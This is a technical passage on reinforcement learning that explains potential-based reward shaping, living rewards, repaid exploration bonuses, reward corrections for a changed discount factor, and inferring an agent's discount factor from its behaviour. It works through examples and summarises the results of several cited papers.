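With k = 1 and γ = 0.9, the potential is −10. The terminal state must still have a potential of zero, so the shaping reward for entering it is 0 − (−10) = 10 instead of 1. A living reward k therefore leaves the optimal policy unchanged only if the agent also receives k/(1−γ) on exit, which equals the value of receiving k forever. By the leave-or-stay formula, this is the terminal reward that makes the agent indifferent to when it leaves.

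The exit reward that makes the agent indifferent between staying and exiting depends on γ. In the earlier example, with a living reward of 1 and an exit reward of 10, the agent is indifferent only at γ = 0.9, so a designer who chose these numbers for that γ would have to recalculate the exit reward after changing γ.

The common penalty of 1 per step would be neutral at γ = 0.99 only if reaching the goal also carried a penalty of 100. Designers usually leave out that second penalty on purpose because they want the agent to hurry. The omission matters more when someone adds a constant just to help learning. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a 2022 paper by Sun and colleagues recommended constant shifts of the reward without the condition on terminal states. Kobayashi's pendulum experiments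 also omitted this condition.

### Shifting the potential to suit the learner

Adding a constant to the potentials doesn't change the optimal policy, provided the terminal potentials stay at zero. It can still change how quickly an agent learns. Müller and Kudenko studied this effect, which depends on γ and the agent's initial values.

Many algorithms keep an estimate Q of the return from each action in each state. Suppose all these estimates begin at the same number, Q₀. After the first try of an action, the algorithm moves its estimate towards

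r + F + γQ₀,

where r is the original reward and F is the shaping reward. The estimate rises only if r + F is greater than (1−γ)Q₀. An agent that favours the action with the highest estimate will then tend to repeat the action, and otherwise it will tend to try something else.

With γ = 0.95, Q₀ = 1 and r = 0, the estimate rises only if the shaping reward is above 0.05. A step in the right direction that earns 0.02 makes the action look worse than the ones the agent hasn't tried. With Q₀ = −1, the threshold is −0.05, so even a step that earns −0.02 makes the action look better than the untried ones.

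Müller and Kudenko illustrate this with a potential that should be ideal, the optimal value of each state. With correct shaping, every optimal action earns 0 and every other action earns less, so the agent needs to look only one step ahead. But on a 25-by-25 grid, agents with initial Q-values of 1 or −1 still hadn't found a good policy after 100,000 training steps. Agents that started from 0 improved quickly, though their results took longer to stabilise.

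The remedy is to add b/(γ−1) to every potential outside the terminal states. This adds b to the reward of every step that doesn't end the episode, just like a living reward. Choosing

b = (1−γ)Q₀ − r

cancels both the usual reward and the effect of the starting estimates. An improvement then raises the estimate if its original shaping reward is positive. The size of the shift depends heavily on γ:

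| Usual reward r | Starting estimate Q₀ | γ | b | Change in potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | −1 |
| 0 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.95 | 1 | −20 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 | −100 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.99 | −1 | 100 |

No constant shift can correct the sign of every shaping reward, because the smallest improvement that produces a positive reward still depends on the current potential. Müller and Kudenko therefore used potentials that grow exponentially, raising 32 to the power of a progress score between 0 and 1. An improvement of δ in the score then produces a positive reward if γ × 32^δ is greater than 1. Whatever the current score, δ must exceed about 0.015 at γ = 0.95 and 0.003 at γ = 0.99.

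They tested the shift in three environments:

- In a grid where the agent has to reach the opposite corner, they used γ = 0.95 and starting estimates of −1, 0 and 1. When only the goal gave a reward, agents found the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only with the value of b that the formula gives.
- In Cart Pole, where the agent gets 1 for every step it keeps a pole upright, they used γ = 0.99 and a neural network. Agents with b at or below zero learned faster and reached a better policy than agents without shaping. Agents with b above zero scored close to zero.
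- In Mountain Car, where every step costs 1, they again used γ = 0.99 and a neural network, with speed as the measure of progress. Only b = 0 and b = 1 led to policies that solved the task reliably, and b = 1 gave the best ones, as the formula predicts.

Müller and Kudenko report the gains as learning curves, not as a single number. The result is clearest in the grid, where agents either learned the task or made almost no progress. For the neural networks, they corrected only for the usual reward, because starting estimates vary between states and can change before the agent visits those states. They didn't compare different values of γ on the same task, so only the algebra supports the role of γ in the formula.

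The shift can also create large rewards at the end of an episode. When every step in the grid gave a reward of −1, the correct shift lowered every potential by 20 except the terminal one, which had to stay at zero. Ending the episode therefore earned an extra 20, whether the agent reached the goal or ran out of time. Some agents learned the task very quickly, while others kept returning to the place where an earlier episode had timed out. In Cart Pole, a positive b similarly rewards dropping the pole, which may explain the poor scores there. The shaping left the optimal policy unchanged in both cases, but the agents didn't always find it.

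Wiewiora (2003) proved that, for simple versions of Q-learning, shaping with the agent's own discount factor has the same effect on learning as starting each estimate at Φ(s) and using no shaping. Its influence therefore fades as the agent gains experience. With a mismatched discount factor, the equivalence fails because the agent keeps receiving (γ′ − γ)Φ(s′) however long it trains.

### Bonuses that an agent has to repay

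Many designers reward agents for exploring, for example with a bonus for entering rarely visited states. Such bonuses depend on the agent's history, so a fixed potential for each state can't describe them. They can also change the optimal policy, because collecting bonuses may yield more reward than finishing the task.

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, extend the theorem to potentials that depend on anything the agent has seen or done. For an episode that ends at step N, the optimal policy stays the same if, at every step t, the expected value of

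γᴺ⁻ᵗΦ_N − Φ_t

doesn't depend on the action the agent takes at that step. Setting the final potential to zero is one way to meet this condition. Their method is another. It pays the exploration bonuses as usual and subtracts their total on the last step of the episode.

Discounting makes the repayment larger than the bonus. The agent gives less weight to the last step than to the step when it received the bonus, so a bonus of 1 requires a repayment of 1/γ for a delay of one step, 1/γ² for two steps, and so on:

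| Delay before repayment | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.995 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.01 | 1.005 | 1.001 |
| 100 steps | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 500 steps | 152 | 12.3 | 1.6 |
| 4,500 steps | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 6 × 10⁹ | 90 |

The method worked in a small grid with a key and a locked door, where episodes lasted at most 640 steps. Forbes and colleagues also tried subtracting the average bonus from each step, which again shifts the potential by a constant. With γ = 0.995 and the largest bonuses, agents trained this way learned the task in about 1.3 million steps and then needed 51 steps per episode, compared with 6.1 million and 62 for agents with ordinary bonuses. Without the subtraction, agents almost always ran out of time, even though the same guarantee applied. With γ = 0.99 and smaller bonuses, agents with ordinary bonuses learned slightly faster but took slightly longer to reach the goal.

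*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested exploration bonuses that are later deducted in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with very rare rewards. With γ = 0.99 for the bonuses and episodes of up to 4,500 steps, the final penalties were on the order of 10¹⁹. The agents almost immediately learned to stay still and never scored a point. Deducting each bonus after a shorter delay worked better, and a delay of one step worked best, but even those agents scored less than agents with ordinary bonuses.

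Their alternative, which doesn't require the bonuses to cancel over an episode, estimates the returns from the game's own rewards and from the bonuses separately. It adjusts a bonus only when the bonus would make a worse action look better or a best action look worse. They prove that this preserves the optimal policies if the estimates are accurate and training settles on a policy that no change to a single action would improve. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a version that phased in the adjustments during training scored higher than ordinary bonuses did (p = 0.038). The adjustment still subtracts the estimated value of future bonuses from the next state onward, multiplied by γ, so γ must be the discount factor that the agent applies to those bonuses.

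## Can a different reward cancel a change of discount factor, and can behaviour reveal γ?

Shaping with the wrong discount factor adds a reward proportional to the potential of the next state, which can change the optimal policy. A designer can add the same kind of term on purpose to keep the optimal policy the same when the discount factor changes.

Suppose the designer wants the behaviour that is optimal at γ, but the agent will discount by γ*. Write V* for the optimal values at γ. The designer adds (γ − γ*)V*(s′) to the reward for each move to a next state s′. An agent with γ* then compares actions by

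[r + (γ − γ*)V*(s′)] + γ*V*(s′) = r + γV*(s′).

The right-hand side is the quantity an agent with discount factor γ would use to compare actions under the original rewards. Every action therefore has the same value as before, so V* satisfies the Bellman equation of the new problem. When γ* is below 1, that equation has only one solution, so V* is also the optimal value function of the new problem, and the same policies are optimal. The same holds when transitions are random.

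The fork between 0, 1, 1, 1, … and 1, 0, 0, 0, … provides a simple check. At γ = 0.9, the state where the agent receives 1 on every step is worth 10. To make an agent with γ* = 0.4 behave like one with 0.9, the designer adds (0.9 − 0.4) × 10 = 5 to every move into or within that state. The first stream becomes 5, 6, 6, 6, …, which is worth 5 + 6 × 0.4/0.6 = 9. The second stream is still worth 1, because its first move leads to a state worth 0.

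| Agent's discount factor | Rewards | Endless stream | Single reward | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | original | 9 | 1 | stream |
| 0.4 | original | 0.67 | 1 | single |
| 0.4 | corrected to match 0.9 | 9 | 1 | stream |
| 0.9 | corrected to match 0.4 | 0.67 | 1 | single |

Correct shaping preserves the differences in value between all policies, but this correction preserves only the optimal policies and their values. A mistake still reduces value by the same amount at the step where the agent makes it, but the agent now discounts later mistakes by γ* instead of γ. Suppose one policy makes a mistake that loses 1 at the start, and another makes a mistake that loses 2 five steps later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the losses are 1 and 1.18, so the first policy is better. With 0.4, they are 1 and 0.02, so the second is better. A nearly optimal policy for the corrected problem may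 therefore be a poor one for the original.

Turner and colleagues prove a version of this result for rewards that depend only on the current state. For any two discount factors strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a new reward that gives the same optimal policies and the same optimal values:

R′(s) = V*(s) − γ* × (best expected value of the next state).

In the earlier environment, where the agent can stay in X or go through Y to Z, with rewards of 1, 0 and 2, an agent with a discount factor of 0.3 should stay in X. The new rewards below make it go to Z, as an agent with a discount factor of 0.8 would under the original rewards.

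| State | Original reward | V* at γ = 0.8 | New reward for γ* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 7.4 | 5 |
| Y | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| Z | 2 | 10 | 7 |

With the new rewards and γ* = 0.3, an agent in X gets about 7.1 by staying there and 7.4 by going through Y to Z. The construction needs γ* above 0, because an agent that counts only the reward of its current state has no reason to prefer one action over another.

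### Correcting with an estimate

However, the correction requires V*, the solution of the original problem. A designer who has V* and knows the rules of the environment can already find the best action by looking one step ahead, so an exact correction saves no work. The correction can help only if a rough guess at V* is good enough.

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, put a guess h in place of V* and train the agent at a lower discount factor. They prove that if h is within ε of V* in every state, perhaps after adding a constant to h, then solving the corrected problem perfectly loses at most

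ε(1−γ*)²/(1−γ)²

of the original return. With γ = 0.99 and γ* = 0.9, the limit is 100ε. That is a worst case, but it gives little comfort to someone whose guess is off by more than a trace. Setting h to zero everywhere just lowers the discount factor.

The guess's pattern across states matters more than its size. Cheng and colleagues lowered the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.45 in a row of ten states and tried two guesses. The values of an agent that moves at random, which rose and fell along the row in the same way as V*, led to the optimal policy. The values of a short-sighted agent did not, even though that agent earned more from the starting state.

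In practice, they raised the discount factor back to its original value during training, which shrinks the correction to zero and limits the damage from a bad guess. They tested this on five simulated robot tasks with 30 runs each. On an arm-reaching task with sparse rewards, the standard algorithm learned poorly with or without potential-based shaping, while the corrected version learned quickly. The corrected version also learned faster on the other four tasks, although the gain was minor on one and it may have converged to a worse policy on another. Lowering the discount factor without a useful guess did not improve learning.

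Another way to avoid the catch is to improve the guess in rounds. *Beyond the One Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) solves a problem with a smaller discount factor and a reward built from the current value estimate, then uses the solution as the next estimate. At the fork, with γ = 0.9 and γ* = 0.4, an initial guess of 0 for the value at the start of the stream becomes 1.67, then 3.06, then 4.21, and approaches 10. Each round removes a sixth of the remaining error. The first round still favours the single reward, by 1 to 0.67, but the second favours the stream, by 2.06 to 1, even though the estimate is still far below 10.

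*Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses a reward of the same form as the correction above, with κγ as the lower discount factor and κ between 0 and 1. At κ = 0 each round looks only one step ahead, and at κ = 1 the first round solves the whole original problem. In *Multi-step Greedy Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Tomar, Efroni and Ghavamzadeh (2019) used two standard deep-learning algorithms to solve each round. They report that this gave better results on Atari games and simulated robots than using those algorithms alone, but only for the right range of κ.

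### Learning a replacement reward

A program could also learn the replacement reward from experience. In *Reward Tweaking*, Tessler and Mannor (2020) wanted agents to maximise their total undiscounted reward over a fixed number of steps, but to train at a lower γ because deep-learning methods often become unstable when γ is close to 1. They use the correction with a target discount factor of 1 to prove that a suitable reward exists. Since the value of a state depends on how many steps remain, the new reward must also depend on time.

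The second proof does not use V*. If the agent can observe the time step, the designer can divide the reward at step t by γᵗ, which exactly cancels the discounting for every policy. But at γ = 0.99, a reward at step 1,000 has to be about 23,000 times its original size, which is likely to make training unstable.

Tessler and Mannor therefore trained a reward model on pairs of segments from the agent's experience. The model learned to assign rewards whose discounted sum was higher for whichever segment had the higher total true reward, while the agent trained on the model's rewards.

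They illustrated the idea on a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a wall, except in a puddle, where a step gives −0.5. Below γ ≈ 0.7, an ordinary agent prefers to stay in the puddle and gets a total reward of −11, when the best possible is −6.5. Their replacement rewards for this grid come from the formula, so this example confirms the algebra but not the learning method.

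The main test of the learning method used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, in episodes of 1,000 steps. The ordinary algorithm did best at γ ≈ 0.99, with an average total reward of about 3,200, and learned rewards raised this to about 3,400. Learned rewards also improved results at most lower values of γ, though results varied more between runs as γ fell. Above 0.99, training was unstable with or without learned rewards. Each setting had only five runs, so the 6% gain at γ ≈ 0.99 is weak evidence.

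Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that if states can recur, raising γ may never make the discounted optimum match the undiscounted one. In their example, an agent receives a reward of −1 for moving from a first state to a second. It can then finish, for another −1, or go back, for a reward equal to γ. From the first state, looping forever has a discounted return of −1 and finishing has −1 − γ, so looping is better at every γ below 1. Without discounting, each loop loses 1 − γ, so the total falls without limit, while finishing gives a total of −2.

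The example changes the reward along with γ, which weakens the conclusion. If going back always gives a reward of 0.99, looping is better only when γ + γ² is below 1.99, which means γ below about 0.997. Yin and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the gap that becomes infinite when episodes can go on forever, but an infinite upper limit doesn't show that the gap is large. In a finite task with fixed rewards, a high enough γ closes the gap, provided every policy has a definite undiscounted total, finite or infinite. But recurring states can push the required γ closer to 1 than a training algorithm can handle, so the gap remains a concern in practice.

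One of their remedies is to change the terminal state's value. In the example, a terminal value of 2/γ makes finishing from the second state worth 1, compared with 0 for looping. The values their theorems guarantee can be extreme. For a ten-state test with positive rewards and γ = 0.99, the formula gives a terminal value below −2,000.

The other remedy rewrites the rewards in stored episodes. Suppose one episode has a total reward of 10 and a discounted return of 3, while another has a total reward of 8 and a discounted return of 5. The method gives the first episode the discounted return of 5, because its total is higher, and spreads the difference evenly over that episode's rewards. It also widens the gaps between the best episodes' returns, which discounting tends to narrow.

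Yin and colleagues switched to this method halfway through training on two lunar-landing tasks and two simulated walking robots. At γ = 0.97 it improved results on all four, and on the landing tasks it did about as well as ordinary training at 0.99. With episodes of up to 8,000 steps, the method at γ = 0.99 ended with better results than ordinary training at 0.999. The results are averages over five runs, and they depended a good deal on the setting that controls the gaps. On one landing task, changing it from 0.1 to 0.4 cut one algorithm's score from 218 to 119.

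The rewritten rewards lack the guarantee that the exact correction has. The same action in the same state can receive different rewards in different episodes. A lucky episode from a bad policy can also outrank an unlucky one from a good policy, so ranking episodes does not reliably rank the policies that produced them.

### Finding γ when the reward is known

The calculations can also run backwards, from behaviour to the discount factor. At the fork, an observer who knows the rewards and sees an agent take the endless stream can conclude that its γ is at least 1/2. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues do this for any finite MDP, given the agent's action in every state. Smallwood's theorem, that neighbouring optimal policies differ in one state, keeps the search short. Their algorithm has four steps:

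1. List every policy that differs from the observed one in a single state.
2. For each, solve a polynomial equation to find any γ at which it ties with the observed policy.
3. Keep the ties at which the observed policy is optimal, and add 0 to the list.
4. Sort the list and test the observed policy at the midpoint of each gap, including the gap between the last number and 1. If it is optimal there, it is optimal throughout the gap.

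Suppose a taxi driver waits in town 2 and cruises in the other two towns. This policy ties with cruising everywhere at γ ≈ 0.14, and with waiting in both towns 2 and 3 at γ ≈ 0.52. These two values divide the range from 0 to 1 into three intervals, with midpoints 0.07, 0.33 and 0.76. Of these midpoints, the policy is optimal only at 0.33, so the driver's γ is between 0.14 and 0.52.

The answer is a range because small changes in γ usually don't change the optimal policy. It can be several separate ranges because a policy can stop being optimal as γ rises and become optimal again at a higher γ. In the earlier choice between rewards of 4, 0, 10 and rewards of 0, 13, 0, an agent that takes the first plan could have any γ up to 0.5 or from 0.8 upwards, so its choice doesn't show whether it is patient or impatient.

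Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues extend the method to agents that are slightly worse than optimal. If an agent at the fork takes the single reward and the observer allows a 10% shortfall, the range of possible γ grows from 0–0.5 to 0–0.526.

More environments narrow the range, because each has indifference points in different places. If the same agent takes the endless stream over an immediate 1 but takes an immediate 9 over the stream, its γ is between 0.5 and 0.9. In a simulated case study, Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues gave an agent with γ = 0.9 a series of 20 environments with changing rewards and transition probabilities, and intersected the ranges:

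| States | Actions | Final range for γ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.90 to 0.90 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.87 to 0.90 |
| 50 | 7 | 0.87 to 0.91 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.90 to 0.90 |

The case study's conditions were nearly ideal for inferring γ, because the agent was exactly optimal, its γ never changed, and the observer knew every reward and saw an action for every state. One mistake by a real person or a trained agent could rule out the true γ or leave no value that fits the behaviour.

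### Impatience or a different taste?

If the observer doesn't know the reward and nothing restricts what it could be, even a complete optimal policy in a single environment gives no information about the agent's γ. This is because any policy that is optimal for some reward at one γ is also optimal for another reward at any other γ strictly between 0 and 1. For example, an agent that turns down the endless stream for an immediate 1 may have γ = 0.4 and value the stream at 1 per step, or have γ = 0.9 and value it at less than 1/9 per step.

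Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, usually avoids the problem by assuming a γ. The correction gives the size of the resulting error. If the agent uses γ and the observer assumes γ*, the behaviour fits the reward

r + (γ − γ*)V*(s′)

exactly. An observer who overestimates the agent's patience will therefore tend to underestimate how much it likes moving to states with good prospects. Watching how often the agent picks each action doesn't help. A common model, called Boltzmann rationality, assumes that agents choose better actions more often, with probabilities that depend on the differences in worth between actions. The correction leaves the worth of every action unchanged, so it leaves those probabilities unchanged too.

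Even an observer who knows γ can't determine the reward completely, because potential-based shaping changes the reward without changing the optimal behaviour. This is harmless unless someone uses the inferred reward with a different discount factor. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 can leave for a reward of 5 or stay for 0 per step. It leaves, which is optimal under the true reward but also under a reward of −5 for leaving and −1 for each step of staying. This second reward is the true one shaped with a potential of 10 in that state. If a designer gives it to an agent with γ = 0.5, staying forever is worth −2 and leaving is worth −5, so the agent stays, whereas it would leave under the true reward.

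Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general and also arises with hyperbolic and other forms of discounting. They consider environments where every episode must end within a fixed number of steps. They define three kinds of agent, because an agent whose preferences change over time has no single best plan. In their gym example, a "resolute" agent keeps to its first plan and exercises, a "naïve" one buys a membership but goes home instead, and a "sophisticated" one foresees that it would go home, so it never buys a membership. For Boltzmann versions of the naïve and sophisticated agents, they prove that behaviour determines the reward up to a modified form of potential shaping, which lowers the value of all actions in a state by the same amount.

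Two further theorems cover all three kinds of agent and concern the use of an inferred reward with another discount function, meaning another list of weights for delayed rewards:

- If the two functions give different weights to a reward one step away, then for every true reward there is a second reward that produces the same behaviour under the first function and different behaviour under the second. This holds in almost any environment where the agent's actions affect which states it reaches.
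- If the functions first differ at a longer delay that an episode can still reach, there is at least one environment where the same thing happens.

The first theorem covers two agents with constant discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99. A hyperbolic agent with κ = 1 and an agent with γ = 1/2 both give the next step a weight of 1/2. Only the second theorem distinguishes them, because the hyperbolic agent gives the step after that a weight of 1/3 and the other agent gives it 1/4.

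These theorems assume that the observer knows how the agent discounts. Skalse and Abate leave the case where the observer assumes the wrong discount function to further work. For constant discount factors, the formula above gives one reward that the observer might infer. How much harm an error in this reward causes depends on where the reward is used next. In the same environment with the same assumed γ*, it predicts the agent's choices perfectly.

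A second environment can separate impatience from taste if it changes the timing and leaves the rewards alone. Suppose an observer finds that an agent is indifferent between an immediate 0.67 and an endless stream that starts one step later. Both of these agents fit:

| Agent | Worth if the stream starts after one step | Worth if it starts after two |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.4, values the stream at 1 per step | 0.67 | 0.27 |
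| γ = 0.9, values the stream at 0.074 per step | 0.67 | 0.60 |

Now the observer delays the stream by another step and offers an immediate 0.4. The first agent takes the 0.4 and the second waits. If the observer can also find the new point of indifference, dividing it by the old one gives γ. Changing the size of the stream but not its timing would not distinguish the two agents, because its value would change by the same factor for both.

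The method works only if the agent values the same things equally in both environments. If the second environment adds new outcomes, the observer could attribute the new choices to the unknown rewards of those outcomes. Skalse and Abate cite Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), who study how combining several environments reduces the ambiguity of the reward for agents with a constant γ. Giwa and Lee (2021) estimate the reward and γ together, but Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues note that Giwa and Lee's search finds only a local optimum. In a single environment with an unrestricted reward, a better search still wouldn't identify the true pair, because many combinations of reward and γ fit the behaviour equally well.
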